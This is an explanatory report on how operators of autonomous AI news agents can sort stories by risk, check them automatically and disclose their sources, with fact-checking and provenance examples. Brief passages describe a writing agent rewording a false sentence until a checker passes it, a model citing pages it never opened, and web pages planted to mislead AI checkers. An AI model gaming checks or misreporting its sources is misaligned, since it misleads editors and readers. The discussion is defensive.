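| Alert about a large earthquake | 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 200,000 | 1,000 |
| Accusation against a named person | 1 in 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

The accusation gets a high severity because every reader who believes it adds to the damage to one person's job, friendships and reputation. Overall, the accusation scores 2,000 times as much as the earnings brief. Severity is largely a matter of opinion, and a new operator won't know its error rate. But even if the operator has overestimated both by a factor of ten for the accusation, it would still score 100, or 20 times as much as the brief. Rough guesses are good enough when the gaps are this wide, but they aren't much use for ranking two stories that score 400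 and 600.

An operator deciding where to assign an editor needs to know each story's expected harm, the check's detection rate (the share of errors it finds) and how long the check takes. Suppose an editor spends five minutes comparing the earnings brief with the company's announcement and finds half of all serious errors. She prevents 2.5 points of expected harm, or half a point a minute. If she instead spends eight hours on the accusation, phoning people and asking for documents, and finds 60 per cent of serious errors, she prevents 6,000 points, or 12.5 a minute. Although checking the accusation takes all day, it prevents 25 times as much expected harm per minute.

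The earthquake alert is a harder case because waiting also does harm. People who have just felt their house shake want to know where the earthquake was and whether to expect more. Suppose a five-minute call to a seismologist would catch 90 per cent of false alerts, preventing 900 points of expected harm. If the delay harms each of the 200,000 readers by a hundredth of a point, the total harm is 2,000 points, and the call does more harm than good. An automatic check of the date takes a fraction of a second, so the operator can run it on every alert.

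The same arithmetic shows why an operator can't ignore the low-risk stories. One earnings brief scores only 5, but 3,000 of them score 15,000, more than the accusation. Their errors also aren't independent, because a fault in a template can affect the briefs on every company that has split its shares. An editor who reads only one brief may not see the pattern. Testing the template before it runs is a much better use of an editor's day than reading a few dozen briefs.

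When nobody checks a story before publication, it is easy to underestimate how many people will read an error before it is corrected. Staff at a well-known site will hear about a false earthquake alert within minutes, but staff at a small site may never hear about a false figure in an earnings brief, and people can go on reading it for years.

### Thresholds, holds, samples and stop switches

The operator can use the scores by setting thresholds. For example, it might let stories below 100 go out unread. Stories between 100 and 5,000 could go out after automatic input checks, with an editor reading them immediately afterwards, and stories above 5,000 would wait for a person. With these thresholds, the earnings brief goes out unread, the earthquake alert goes out if its date and location pass the checks, and the accusation waits for a person.

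Some sites use a threshold to screen for quality instead of risk. Moj Kraj, a Croatian site that covers more than 124 localities from over 2,000 sources, scores its AI-written drafts on factors including neutrality. Only 20 to 30 of about 100 drafts a day score highly enough to be published, according to Abu-Fadel. This probably removes a lot of bad writing, but a neutral draft can still name the wrong man. A quality score can't replace a risk score, because an accusation is more dangerous when it is well written.

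A hold keeps a story unpublished until it meets a stated condition, such as having a second source. The operator has to decide what happens if nobody responds. If the software publishes a held story after an hour without a response, the hold protects readers only if an editor responds within that hour. Keeping the story on hold is safer, even if it goes stale. The software should also record why it held the story, so that the editor knows whether to find a missing source or check a suspicious date.

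To find out whether the unread stories are as safe as the operator assumed, an editor picks a random sample of them after publication and checks each one fully against the original sources. Waiting for complaints isn't a substitute, because readers notice only some errors and report even fewer.

The sample has to be fairly large. An editor who checks a random sample and finds no errors can be about 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below three divided by the sample size. An operator with 650 unread stories who checks 5 per cent of them, or about 33, and finds nothing wrong can conclude only that the error rate is probably below 9 per cent. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take about 300 stories without an error, or 100 hours of work at 20 minutes each. AP in effect began with a sample of 100 per cent and dropped to zero once the templates worked. An operator using language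 models has more reason to keep sampling, because a new model or a new kind of source can change the error rate.

A stop switch halts publication of all stories or of one type of story. The software can trigger it when something unusual happens, such as ten earthquake alerts in a minute or a data feed that changes format. The operator also needs a list of everything the faulty process has already published, because the switch only stops new stories.

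A switch that needs a person works only when that person is available. Ingram recounts that Merket told Wired he once ran RuntimeWire by text message while camping in Big Bend National Park, with no internet except on his phone, and published more than 80 articles that week. If an agent had published a serious falsehood while he was out of range, the site would have needed either an automatic stop or a second person who could turn it off.

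### When the agent gets the risk wrong

Critics object that the agent usually has to decide which stories are risky, and it can misjudge the risk for the same reason that it gets the story wrong. The errors that most need an editor's attention may therefore be the least likely to get it. For example, an agent that confuses a businessman with a convicted fraudster of the same name may treat the conviction as an established fact from a public record and see no need for an editor to check the story.

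The wording of a story can also hide the danger. "Council sells pool site to Peter Holt for £2m, half its value" looks like routine property news and mentions no crime, but anyone who knows the town will read it as a suggestion that somebody did Holt a favour. Ingram mentions a RuntimeWire story about a lawsuit in which X accuses a former manager of taking $12,000 in cryptocurrency and bribing employees to restore scam accounts. An agent could correctly classify this as either a summary of a court document or an accusation of bribery. A summary that turns "X alleges" into "he took" may lose the legal protection for fair court reports.

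Even a small rate of misclassification matters. Suppose a site handles 20 accusations a month, each with the expected harm in the table, and its agent recognises 95 per cent of them. One accusation a month still goes out unread, and its expected harm equals that of 2,000 earnings briefs. An operator that improves the briefs but never tests the sorting is neglecting the larger risk.

Supporters reply that the operator can sort stories with fixed rules instead of leaving the sorting to the agent. The rules can list what may go out unread, such as an earnings brief from a known data supplier with every figure inside its normal range. Everything else waits for a person, including kinds of story that the operator never thought of. With a list of forbidden topics, those stories would be published unread. A second AI system could also check the agent's classification, if it doesn't tend to make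 the same mistakes. The editor who samples unread stories can look for any that should have been held for review, as well as for factual errors.

Human editors misjudge risk too. Rolling Stone's editors knew that the gang rape accusation in their story was serious, but published the story with a question unresolved. A fair test would compare an autonomous publishing agent's sorting of stories by risk with that of a tired editor who has 40 stories to get through, but no one seems to have published such a comparison.

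The reply works well for earnings, earthquakes and sports results, where the data comes in a standard form and the operator can list nearly everything that might go wrong. It is less convincing for a site like RuntimeWire, whose agents read posts, filings and web pages on any subject in technology. Most of those stories name a person or a company, so a cautious list would send nearly all of them to Merket. He published about 21 articles a day in the first 11 weeks and, going by the six-in-ten figure, made the final decision on about 13 of them. Merket already works 14 to 16 hours a day, according to Salkever, so a stricter rule would probably force him to hire an editor or publish less.

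## The view that other AI systems can do the checking

An operator who can't hire more editors can have another AI system check each story, as the Italian site Redazione Zero does. Supporters argue that only machines can read the volume of text that machines write. Even Der Spiegel, which has one of the world's largest fact-checking departments, publishes more articles a day than its checkers can cover, according to the Online News Association's *Case Study* of the magazine's AI tool.

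Caulfield (2026) makes the boldest version of the argument in *Manual fact-checking is over*. He ran his fact-checking agent overnight on 82 new photos from X, some authentic and others fake or misleadingly captioned, and judged the results "far beyond what even one person in a thousand could do". But he was judging his own software, and he adds that many of the checks drew on older fact-checking work, so the agent would have less to find if people stopped doing that work.

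Supporters also expect software to check more consistently than people. An editor on her fortieth story of the day may skip a date she would have looked up in the morning, while a program runs the same checks on every draft. In *GauntletScore*, a report on the checking software they sell, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) argue that a safeguard can't depend on a tired person remembering to use it. Their own company sent out an AI-drafted message without checking it, and their software later flagged an error: the message credited a lawyer with a court decision he had only written about.

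But software isn't perfectly consistent either. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) reports that how well a model verifies claims depends partly on how the evidence is organised in its input. The same claim might therefore pass or fail depending on where the relevant sentence appears in a long council paper.

### How an automated check works

Suppose a writing agent produces this draft:

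> The council will close the swimming pool on 1 June. The pool cost £410,000 last year. "We have run out of options," said Anne Marsh, who chairs the finance committee.

The checker first splits the draft into claims that can each be true or false on their own. The draft's last sentence makes two claims, that Marsh said these words and that she chairs the committee.

It then looks for evidence on each claim, such as the council's accounts or a transcript of the meeting. Der Spiegel's prototype uses information the language model learned in training as well as web searches, and the magazine plans to add its own archive. The learned information is the weakest of these sources because an editor can't open it and read the passage.

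Next, the checker compares each claim with the evidence, which may support it, contradict it or leave it unsettled. Der Spiegel's tool turns the result into a confidence score and flags low-scoring claims for a person to investigate.

GauntletScore uses a more elaborate scoring method. It puts multiple-choice questions to AI models from different companies, starts from even odds that the claim is true, and adjusts the odds after each answer. If a model is four times as likely to answer "supported" when a claim is true as when it is false, one such answer moves the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent, and a second, independent one moves them to 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. GauntletScore counts evidence that shares an origin only once, so if both answers rested on the same press release, the probability would stay at 80 per cent.

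Finally, the system passes the draft, returns it to the writing agent or holds it for a person. If the transcript has Marsh saying "nearly run out of options", the checker can return the draft with the correct words. If the only evidence for 1 June is an unapproved council paper, the checker should hold the story, since rewriting won't settle the date. The operator needs to limit how many times a draft can be returned, because a writing agent that keeps rewording a false sentence may eventually find a version that passes.

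A person who receives a held story should see the passage that caused the problem, not just the checker's explanation. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026), which describes a competition for automated fact-checkers, reports that the articles language models write to explain a verdict lag considerably behind those by experts. The models struggle to build a coherent argument from the evidence.

### What a machine can and can't check

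Automated checking is suited to figures, dates and quotations when a reliable document contains the answer. Ordinary code is safer than a language model for arithmetic. Consumer Reports' *AI x Journalism Summit 2026* reports that American City Business Journals, a publisher that looks for stories in public records, at first let a model "do the math". The model invented numbers, so the publisher redesigned the system to have AI help organise the messy records instead.

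Even simple claims can be ambiguous. Gavi's *AI shows promise in the fight against fake news* gives the example "Mark Carney is prime minister", which is true only in Canada. One developer, Sallami, is training her model to detect such claims and prompt for more information. In the swimming pool story, "last year" could mean the calendar year or the financial year, and a checker that uses the wrong year will reject a correct figure or accept an incorrect one.

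The British fact-checking charity Full Fact uses AI for a more limited task. Its *How AI can help fact checkers* describes a tool that searches video transcripts for health claims worth checking and ranks them, but doesn't decide whether they are true. Fact-checkers watch the relevant part of the video and check the claims themselves.

An automated checker is much less useful when a source is lying. It can confirm from a transcript that the rival bidder accused Marsh, but it can't ring the bidder or notice that he changes the subject when a reporter asks about his own bid. Omissions are also hard for it to catch, because it checks only the claims in the draft. If a story leaves out Marsh's meetings with the other two developers, every claim in it can pass the check and the story can still mislead readers.

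### Two experiments with newsrooms made of agents

The experiment by Kraishan and colleagues offers some support for giving the checking to a separate agent. A newsroom-style design had the highest average accuracy and gave perfect answers on 35 of the 50 tasks, compared with 27 to 29 for the other designs. It was about 12 percentage points ahead on tasks that involved judging sources. The least accurate design kept revising its work until the result passed its own review.

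But the overall difference wasn't statistically significant, and the designs differed in several ways at once, so the experiment can't isolate what the editor agent contributed. The scoring software looked for key facts from a reference answer, and an answer could contain all of them plus a false sentence. An editor would also worry that the newsroom design cited the fewest sources, 2.5 per task, with a fifth of its citations to Wikipedia, and that in each of the four designs, at most 8 per cent of answers stated that something couldn't be established.

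*Data Journalist Agent* (Lin, El and colleagues, 2026) describes Data2Story, a system that makes its articles easier to check. It uses seven agents to turn a dataset into an illustrated web article. One searches for background, another analyses the data with code, and others choose the angle, design the graphics, build the page and look for visual defects. The seventh, the Inspector, breaks the finished page into sentences and charts, then links each one to the line of code or the web page behind it, so an editor who doubts a percentage can open the calculation.

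The researchers gave Data2Story the data behind 18 published articles, including pieces from The Economist and the visual-essay site The Pudding. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the new versions, and a model from OpenAI then tried to verify the claims in both sets by running code on the data or opening the cited pages. It could trace 93 per cent of the claims in Data2Story's articles and 25 per cent of those in the originals.

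This comparison heavily favours Data2Story because the verifier received its full trail of code and sources. For the human articles, the verifier had only the text and the data, and had to guess at the method. Lin and colleagues point out that the figures measure whether someone can trace a claim, not whether it is true. A sentence linked to a mistaken web page still counts as a success.

When 53 people compared a Data2Story article with the human original without knowing which was which, 39 preferred Data2Story's version. Two-thirds found the Inspector helpful, though a quarter found it distracting. But Data2Story covered only about half of the claims in the human articles, even though 14 of its 18 versions cited the original article. In a story about repair cafés, Data2Story ranked which objects volunteers managed to fix. The human reporter had used expert testimony to explain that manufacturers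 make some products hard to repair, which wasn't in the data.

### How many errors the checkers find

Hobbs and Hinson tested GauntletScore on 29,320 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a given document. It accepted 82 per cent of the supported claims and caught 77 per cent of the unsupported ones. The average of those two rates, called balanced accuracy, was 79.5 per cent, which matched the best published checker in November 2026.

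GauntletScore caught fewer errors in news. One part of the test compared 558 summaries with full-length news articles, and 57 contained something the article didn't support. GauntletScore caught 33 of these, or 58 per cent. Two of the models it consults caught only 21 and 19 when Hobbs and Hinson used them alone. The errors that the full system caught and a single model missed were mostly small mistakes in otherwise accurate summaries, such as a wrong time or two sides swapped, and checking one sentence at a time often exposed them.

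GauntletScore also rejected about 25 of the 501 sound summaries. Before the check, 10 per cent of the summaries contained an unsupported statement, compared with about 5 per cent of those it passed. Halving the error rate is worthwhile, but a site that publishes 20 passed summaries a day would still publish about one with an unsupported statement.

False alarms limit how strict a checker can be. If a checker has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting each sound claim, independently of the others, an accurate article with 20 claims has a 64 per cent chance of triggering at least one false alarm. Hobbs and Hinson warn that false alarms teach people to ignore the checker. An operator with no staff to investigate the alarms will be tempted to make the checker less strict.

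The test was also easier than newsroom work in that it supplied the document for each claim. A news agent has to find the evidence, which may itself be wrong. Arya, Yenne and Kumar (2026), in *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims*, tested a checker that searches the web. On existing benchmarks, it scored 0.81 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. They caution that fresh claims are harder to check, because evidence is scarce in the first hours and keeps changing.

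### Two checks and a shared mistake

If one check misses a lot, the obvious remedy is to add another. Suppose a share *e* of stories contains an error, and two checks have detection rates *d₁* and *d₂*. If the checks fail independently, the share of stories that still contain an error after both is:

> e × (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 stories contain one error each. The first check finds 60 per cent of the errors and leaves 40. The second finds half of those and leaves 20. Together, the two mediocre checks cut the error rate from 10 per cent to 2 per cent.

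The formula works only if the second check finds the same share of the errors the first one missed as it does of errors in general. Suppose that both checkers search the web, and that 30 of the 100 errors come from one false page, perhaps one planted to deceive AI systems. Both checkers rely on the page and miss all 30. To keep the same overall detection rates, the first must find 60 of the other 70 errors and the second must find 50. If they fail independently on those 70, about three errors get past both (70 × 1/7 × 2/7), so about 33 errors remain in total instead of 20.

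An operator who tested each check separately would still measure detection rates of 60 and 50 per cent, and would wrongly expect 20 errors to remain. A third checker that trusts the same page would still leave at least 30. If the second checker has all the blind spots of the first, it finds only errors that the first has already found, and 40 remain. Newsrooms want two sources to be independent for the same reason.

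AI models share mistakes often enough for this to matter. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. When a model graded weaker ones, it overestimated their accuracy because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistakes.

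Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, studied a task closer to fact-checking. Nine models from seven companies had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time.

Kohli converts this overlap into a number of independent votes. If *k* models have an average correlation *r* between their errors, they are worth:

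> k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Nine models with a correlation of 0.39 are worth about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. People also disagree on many of the items, but even on the easier ones the nine models were worth only 2.7 votes. Human judges shared errors too, though by Kohli's rougher estimate a panel of ten was worth between four and six independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly found that ten AI judges were worth 3.5 votes, and that shared errors persisted across different model families and styles of instruction.

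Majority voting discards some correct answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 91 per cent. For 98 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right. An operator could therefore hold a story whenever any checker flags a problem, instead of letting the majority decide. That should catch more errors, but any checker's false alarm would also hold up a story.

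### Making the checks fail differently

Defenders of automated checking accept that a second copy of the same model adds little, and recommend varying the model, the evidence and the method.

There is fairly good evidence for using a different model as the checker. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models on problems with known answers and found that checking helped more when the checker came from a different model family. The benefit shrank as the two models' answers became more alike. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of different models was better at picking out correct answers than the model that had written them, on all seven sets of test problems. This is compatible with Kohli's result, because replacing the writer's own model as checker can help a lot even if a ninth opinion adds almost nothing.

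It is less clear how much of the gain comes from using a different model. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of software, tutorials and presentation scripts written by one model. Two fresh reviews by that model found 43 per cent of the errors. Replacing one with a review by another company's model raised this to 57 per cent. But that wasn't significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, which may just have been a better reviewer. A cheaper outside model did no better than the original. None of these experiments used news stories. Lu and colleagues also found that checking helped most in mathematics and logic, where a checker can work through the answer again.

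Giving checkers different evidence should help most against a false web page, since the same page can mislead two different models. One checker might use only the council's own records while another searches the web. Hobbs and Hinson's rule about shared origins is designed for this problem, but their test supplied only one text with each claim, so it didn't measure how well the rule works.

Fixed rules and executable tests avoid a language model's blind spots. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, concludes that discoveries are trustworthy when an outside verifier, rather than the model, decides what counts. A program that recalculates a percentage is such a verifier, but it can check only the claims it was designed for. Fixed rules can also be too literal. GauntletScore's rule for comparing numbers with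 the source caught 29 unsupported claims in the full test but wrongly rejected 107 supported ones.

An operator can measure how often two checks miss the same errors by planting known errors in test drafts, as Song did, and counting how many get past both. The planted errors should include false source documents as well as altered figures, because a test that changes only the draft won't show whether both checkers rely on the same false source.

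## The view that readers need to know where material comes from

An agent's checkers can all pass a false story if they trust the same false web page. A reader who can see that the story rests on that one page has some chance of noticing. This is the main argument for telling readers where material comes from. A publisher often has to decide whether to publish a claim before it can find out whether the claim is true, but it nearly always knows where it got the claim and can tell readers.

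Journalists who work with user-generated content (pictures, video and accounts from members of the public) came to this view early because they rarely reach certainty. In *Verifying User-Generated Content*, a chapter of the *Verification Handbook* (2014), Wardle objected to treating verification as a yes or no, since the checks seldom all give clear answers. She expected audiences to start asking what a newsroom had and hadn't confirmed. By then the BBC had adopted standard wording for footage it couldn't verify independently. In the BBC's *Explaining the 'how'*, which introduced BBC Verify, a team of about 60 journalists, the head of BBC News argued that people also want to know how the BBC knows what it reports.

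Such openness can become an excuse for publishing unverified material. A newsroom that airs a frightening video with a note that it couldn't verify the footage still frightens people and leaves them to do the checking. Barot is stricter in *Verifying Images*, another chapter of the handbook, and says that an editor who still has doubts after running every check should not use the picture.

### Five questions about a picture

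Wardle's checks cover whether a picture is the original, who uploaded it, and when and where it was made. *Verifying Online Information*, a guide from First Draft, a non-profit that trained journalists, adds why it was made or posted. BBC journalists likewise ask where and when a video was filmed and why it was posted, according to GoTranscript's *BBC Explains How It Verifies Viral News Videos (Full Transcript)*.

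First Draft puts finding the original first, because a copy can mislead on all the other points. Baydoun points out in *Geolocating White Phosphorus Plumes with Open Source Tools* that people have usually screenshotted and forwarded a war photo many times before it reaches a journalist. The date on a post is the upload date, which may be years after the picture was taken. The uploader may not be the witness. First Draft gives the example of someone in Cairo who films an event and sends the video to a friend in Paris, who posts it.

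Many misleading pictures are genuine but have the wrong caption. During Hurricane Sandy in 2012, people shared a photo of soldiers guarding the Tomb of the Unknown Soldier in the storm, but Barot notes that it was a month old. Full Fact's *Viral clip shows Bangladesh coast not ships stuck in Strait of Hormuz* (2026) identified a video's real location from a shoreline that didn't match. A month later, Full Fact's *Video of red lights in the sky predates suspected drone incident* (2026) found that a clip people had linked to an incident at an American air base in Suffolk was older than the incident. Software that looks for signs of AI generation wouldn't help with any of these, because nobody had faked the pictures.

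First Draft's *Visual Verification Guide* (2017) uses traffic-light colours to grade the answer to each verification question. For motive, finding out online that an uploader belongs to a campaign group earns a lower grade than asking her why she was there. Because each answer has its own grade, a newsroom can say that it is sure of a video's location but unsure of its date.

### A demolition video, step by step

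Suppose on 14 May, while the swimming pool is up for sale but still open, an account on X posts a short video of a digger tearing down a brick wall. The caption says the council is already demolishing the pool and the video was filmed at nine o'clock that morning.

The reporter takes several frames from the video and runs a reverse image search, which looks for matching pictures online. A match from two years ago would end the inquiry. She finds none, but that proves little, because search engines cover only part of the web. She does find the same video on Facebook, where a woman named Dawn Ellis posted it an hour before the account on X did.

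Next she works out the location. A church spire and a row of shops are visible behind the digger. On Google Street View, the spire appears to the left of the shops only from a short stretch of the lane beside the pool, so that is where the camera was.

The shadows give her a check on the time. A two-metre fence post in the video casts a shadow about three metres long, and the sun's height above the horizon follows from those two lengths:

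> sun's elevation = arctan(height of post ÷ length of shadow) = arctan(2 ÷ 3) ≈ 34°

SunCalc, a website that calculates the sun's position, puts the sun about 33 degrees above the horizon for an English town at nine o'clock on 14 May. At one in the afternoon the shadow would have been only about 1.3 metres long, so the caption's time is plausible. But the sun takes nearly the same path in late July, and on the same dates every year, so the shadow can't establish the date. Weather records show a clear morning on 14 May, which fits the video, but so would many other mornings. The best evidence is a sale board on the fence. The council put the pool on the market only in April, so the video must be from the past few weeks.

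CJR's *A master class in how to verify a video using digital tools* recounts how BBC reporters used a similar method to date a video of killings in Cameroon. One building in the video had walls that were missing from a satellite image from November 2014, and another was demolished after February 2016. The soldiers' shadows then helped narrow the period. EBU Spotlight's *Mastering video verification and chronolocation for investigative journalism* recommends confirming any such date with at least two independent sources or methods.

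The reporter now contacts Ellis and first asks whether she is safe. *Eyewitness media advice on ethics and etiquette* points out that someone who films a disaster may still be in danger without realising it, and Ellis may be standing next to a half-demolished wall. The reporter then asks who she is, where she is, when she got there, what she can see and why she is there. Barot writes that, in the BBC's experience, people who were really there describe what they see, often in the present tense, and that vague answers are a reason for caution.

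Ellis says that she is at the bus stop opposite and that the dust is terrible. She sends the original file, which contains the time and coordinates that social media platforms usually strip out. A phone's clock can be wrong, however, and a determined forger can alter the data. The reporter also asks for any other pictures, since few people take only one. The next picture shows the pool intact and the digger tearing down a disused boiler house beside it.

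Every technical check had supported the post on X, but its caption was false. The newspaper can run the video as a story about the boiler house if the reporter gets permission from Ellis, not from the account that copied her video. The reporter also has to tell her how the paper will use it and where else it may appear. Ellis is a lifeguard at the pool and worries about her job, so the paper leaves out her name. The Online News Association allows this exception in its ethics code, where it asks newsrooms to consider how credit could affect contributors before naming them.

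Tracing material to its source can be quick. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, the news agency Storyful found a video of the second explosion on an anonymous YouTube account. Browne's *Verifying a Key Boston Bombing Video* describes how the agency traced it in about ten minutes. Storyful followed a username across several sites to a teenager called Morgan Treacy, who had said that her mother filmed it. The race's website listed one runner called Treacy, whose split times put her near the finish when the bomb went off. Storyful phoned the runner, who confirmed that the video was hers and that news organisations could use it.

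An AI agent could do much of this, though its guesses need checking. In Full Fact's *From London to Java*, ChatGPT supplied coordinates that helped locate one clip from a compilation, but they didn't match the video the fact-checkers were investigating. The agent would probably struggle most with the call, because sources tend to ignore AI reporters. Without the call, it would have published the story about the demolished pool. It would be good at tracing usernames, but an agent that can find a runner's phone number in ten minutes can also identify a witness who has good reason to stay anonymous.

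### How Content Credentials work

Once the newspaper publishes the video, anyone can copy it and add a false caption again. Content Credentials are meant to keep a record of a file's origin attached to the file. They follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include technology companies, camera makers and news organisations. BBC Verify published its first article using the standard on 4 March 2024, according to the blog beSpacific.

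The record, called a manifest, is a block of data containing statements about the file, such as which device made it, when, and how it was edited. The device or program that creates the manifest signs it with a secret number called a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and any change to the signed statements makes the check fail.

A hash binds the manifest to one particular file. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, which is 256 bits long in the commonly used SHA-256. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The manifest includes the hash of the picture, calculated without the bytes that hold the manifest. Software that displays the picture repeats the calculation, and if the numbers differ, the picture has changed since it was signed.

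Honest edits change the hash too. If the newspaper blurs a face in Ellis's video, its editing program creates a new manifest with a new hash and a note about the blur, and keeps the phone's original manifest inside the file. A viewer can follow the chain from the published version back to the phone. But she doesn't have the unblurred video, so she can't recalculate the phone's hash and has to trust that the editing program listed every change.

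Anyone can generate a pair of keys and sign a picture as "BBC News". The standard therefore relies on certificates, in which a recognised authority confirms who holds a key. The C2PA publishes a list of the authorities it accepts. If a signer's certificate doesn't lead back to one of them, the software should warn that the signer is unrecognised, even if the signature is mathematically correct.

A valid signature from a trusted signer shows that the signed record and the file haven't changed since the signing, but not that the statements in the record are true. A camera will sign a photo of a staged scene, or of a screen displaying a fake. The equipment can also go wrong. In September 2025, Nikon revoked the certificates it had issued after a photographer found a way to make its Z6III camera sign a picture that it hadn't taken. A signature on Ellis's video would not have exposed the false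 caption, because the caption wasn't part of the file.

Most pictures don't have Content Credentials, and many websites remove them, so their absence is no reason to think that a picture is fake. A full record of a picture's origin can endanger a witness, because the time, place and device may be enough to identify her. The Content Credentials standard lets a publisher remove such details while disclosing that it has removed something.

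### Why text is harder to mark

An agent's main product is text, and Bontcheva and colleagues note in the EU's code of practice that free-form text can't carry metadata. They define free-form text as a raw sequence of characters with no container, such as the words on a website or in a chat. A PDF is a container, so it can hold a signed manifest, but someone who copies a paragraph out of the PDF takes only the characters. Invisible characters between the words can hold data, but many programs delete them when cleaning up text.

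A text watermark is hidden in the choice of words. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token (a word or part of a word) from several candidates. In one common method, the software uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary at each step into two halves, called green and red. It then makes the model slightly more likely to pick green tokens. Readers don't notice, because a green word such as "shut" works as well as a red one such as "close".

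A detector that has the key counts the green tokens. In an ordinary text of *T* tokens, about *T*/2 would be green by chance, with a standard deviation of √*T*/2 tokens. If 130 tokens out of 200 are green, that is 30 more than expected, or just over four standard deviations, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in 50,000 texts. In a text of 20 tokens, the same 65 per cent is only 13 green tokens, and chance alone produces at least that many about one time in eight.

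This is why the code by Bontcheva and colleagues exempts text of fewer than 200 tokens, roughly 150 English words, from watermarking. They expect the limit to fall as methods improve. For now it exempts much of what a news agent writes, including alerts, short earnings briefs and posts on X. Even above the limit, a text full of names, figures and quotations leaves the model little choice of wording, which weakens the watermark. Rewriting the text with another model can remove the watermark.

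The code lets AI companies restrict the detector for text watermarks to verified experts, including journalists and fact-checkers, because its drafters consider these watermarks unreliable. An ordinary reader may then be unable to check an article. The companies may also log what their systems write so that someone can look up a suspicious text, but the log can't replace the watermark. Neither method would show the reader where the agent got its facts.

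### Who marks and who labels under EU law

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act makes labelling the operator's job. Since 2 August 2026, it has also required the provider, which supplies the AI system, to mark the system's output in a form that machines can detect.

Providers that sign the code promise to mark images, audio, video and text in containers with both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, partly because metadata is easy to lose. Free-form text gets only the watermark. The code encourages but does not require providers to record the system's name, the company behind it and the time, and they may also add the model's version. Providers must also supply a way to detect their marks that is free for the media and fact-checkers, however often they use it.

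The operator's label must be visible without a click by the time someone first sees the material. For an article, the code suggests placing it above the text, near the headline or in a note at the start. The label must show the letters "AI", and the EU offers a free icon. In user tests in several member states, people noticed and understood the icon better when it included a word such as "modified", so it has versions for generated and for modified material.

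The exemption for text that a person has properly reviewed doesn't cover deepfakes, which the Act defines broadly enough to include a realistic image of an existing place. If an agent illustrates its story with an invented photo of a digger in the pool, the photo needs a label even if an editor has approved it.

Breaking these rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever is lower. A media group with a turnover of €1 billion could face a fine of up to €30 million, while a one-person AI news company that takes in €50,000 a year risks at most €1,500. A fine that small may not deter an owner who thinks a label would drive readers away.

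Bontcheva and colleagues state that the label is "not aimed at providing individuals with information about the trustworthiness of the content". Readers learn from it only that AI generated or altered the material. The label is required on an accurate AI summary of the council's accounts that nobody has reviewed, but not on a false accusation written by a person. Someone deciding whether to believe the summary would learn more from a link to the accounts.

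### A record for an agent's article

An agent can keep much better records than a reporter can, because its software can log every page it opens at almost no cost. For the swimming pool story, a useful record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sources | Council accounts, fetched 14 May at 09:12, copy saved; report on a local news site, fetched at 09:13, copy saved |
| Origin of sources | The local report rewrites a council press release |
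| Models | Name and version of the model that wrote the article and of the one that checked it |
| Operator | Name and contact details |
| Reviewer | Nobody before publication; an editor compared the figures with the accounts at 14:00 |
| Changes | 14:10: the loss now refers to the financial year, not the calendar year |

The operator needs saved copies because web pages change. If the council replaces its accounts in June, a bare link will make a correct article look wrong. The operator can also publish a hash of each copy with the article, so that anyone who later sees the copy can check whether someone has altered it. Readers learn from the line about origins that the council is the only source, even though the article cites two pages.

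If one of the models is found to be faulty, naming the models lets the operator find every article it worked on. Similarly, if the council withdraws its accounts because of an error, the operator can search the records for stories to correct. The reviewer's entry should state what the person checked, because "reviewed by an editor" could mean anything from a phone call to a glance at the headline. If the operator keeps an honest public list of changes, it can't fix a mistake quietly.

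The software that fetches the pages should write the list of sources. If the operator asks the model afterwards where its facts came from, the model may name a plausible page it never opened. Even an accurate list doesn't show which source supports which sentence. Data2Story's sentence-by-sentence links come closer to showing this, though some of its test readers found them distracting. A short summary of the sources under the headline, with a link to the full record, would probably distract fewer readers.

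Some of the record has to stay private. If Ellis sent her video to an agent, a public log with her name, the time and her coordinates would expose her more than most human reporters' notebooks would. The operator could publish "video from a witness, original file checked" and let only a named editor open the rest. Readers would have to take that entry on trust, as they do with a newspaper's anonymous sources.

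An operator can also sign a false record, such as one listing an editor who never read the story, and the signature would still be valid. The signature still helps if an independent service adds the date, because the operator then can't rewrite the record after a complaint without leaving evidence. Tracing an anonymous operator from the signature is a separate problem.

AI news outlets currently disclose parts of such a record. Redazione Zero's public charter describes the rules for all its stories but doesn't list the sources for each one. Infobae's editors benefit from traceable sources whether or not readers can also trace them. RuntimeWire's byline can't serve as the record's entry for the reviewer, because it is the same whether or not the founder has read the story.

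## The view that a named publisher must correct errors and answer for them

A good record of sources makes a mistake easier to find, but someone still has to fix it. Every check lets some errors through, as Der Spiegel's did with Claas Relotius's fabricated stories. Supporters of this view conclude that the most important duty comes after publication, when a named person or company should admit mistakes openly and accept the consequences.

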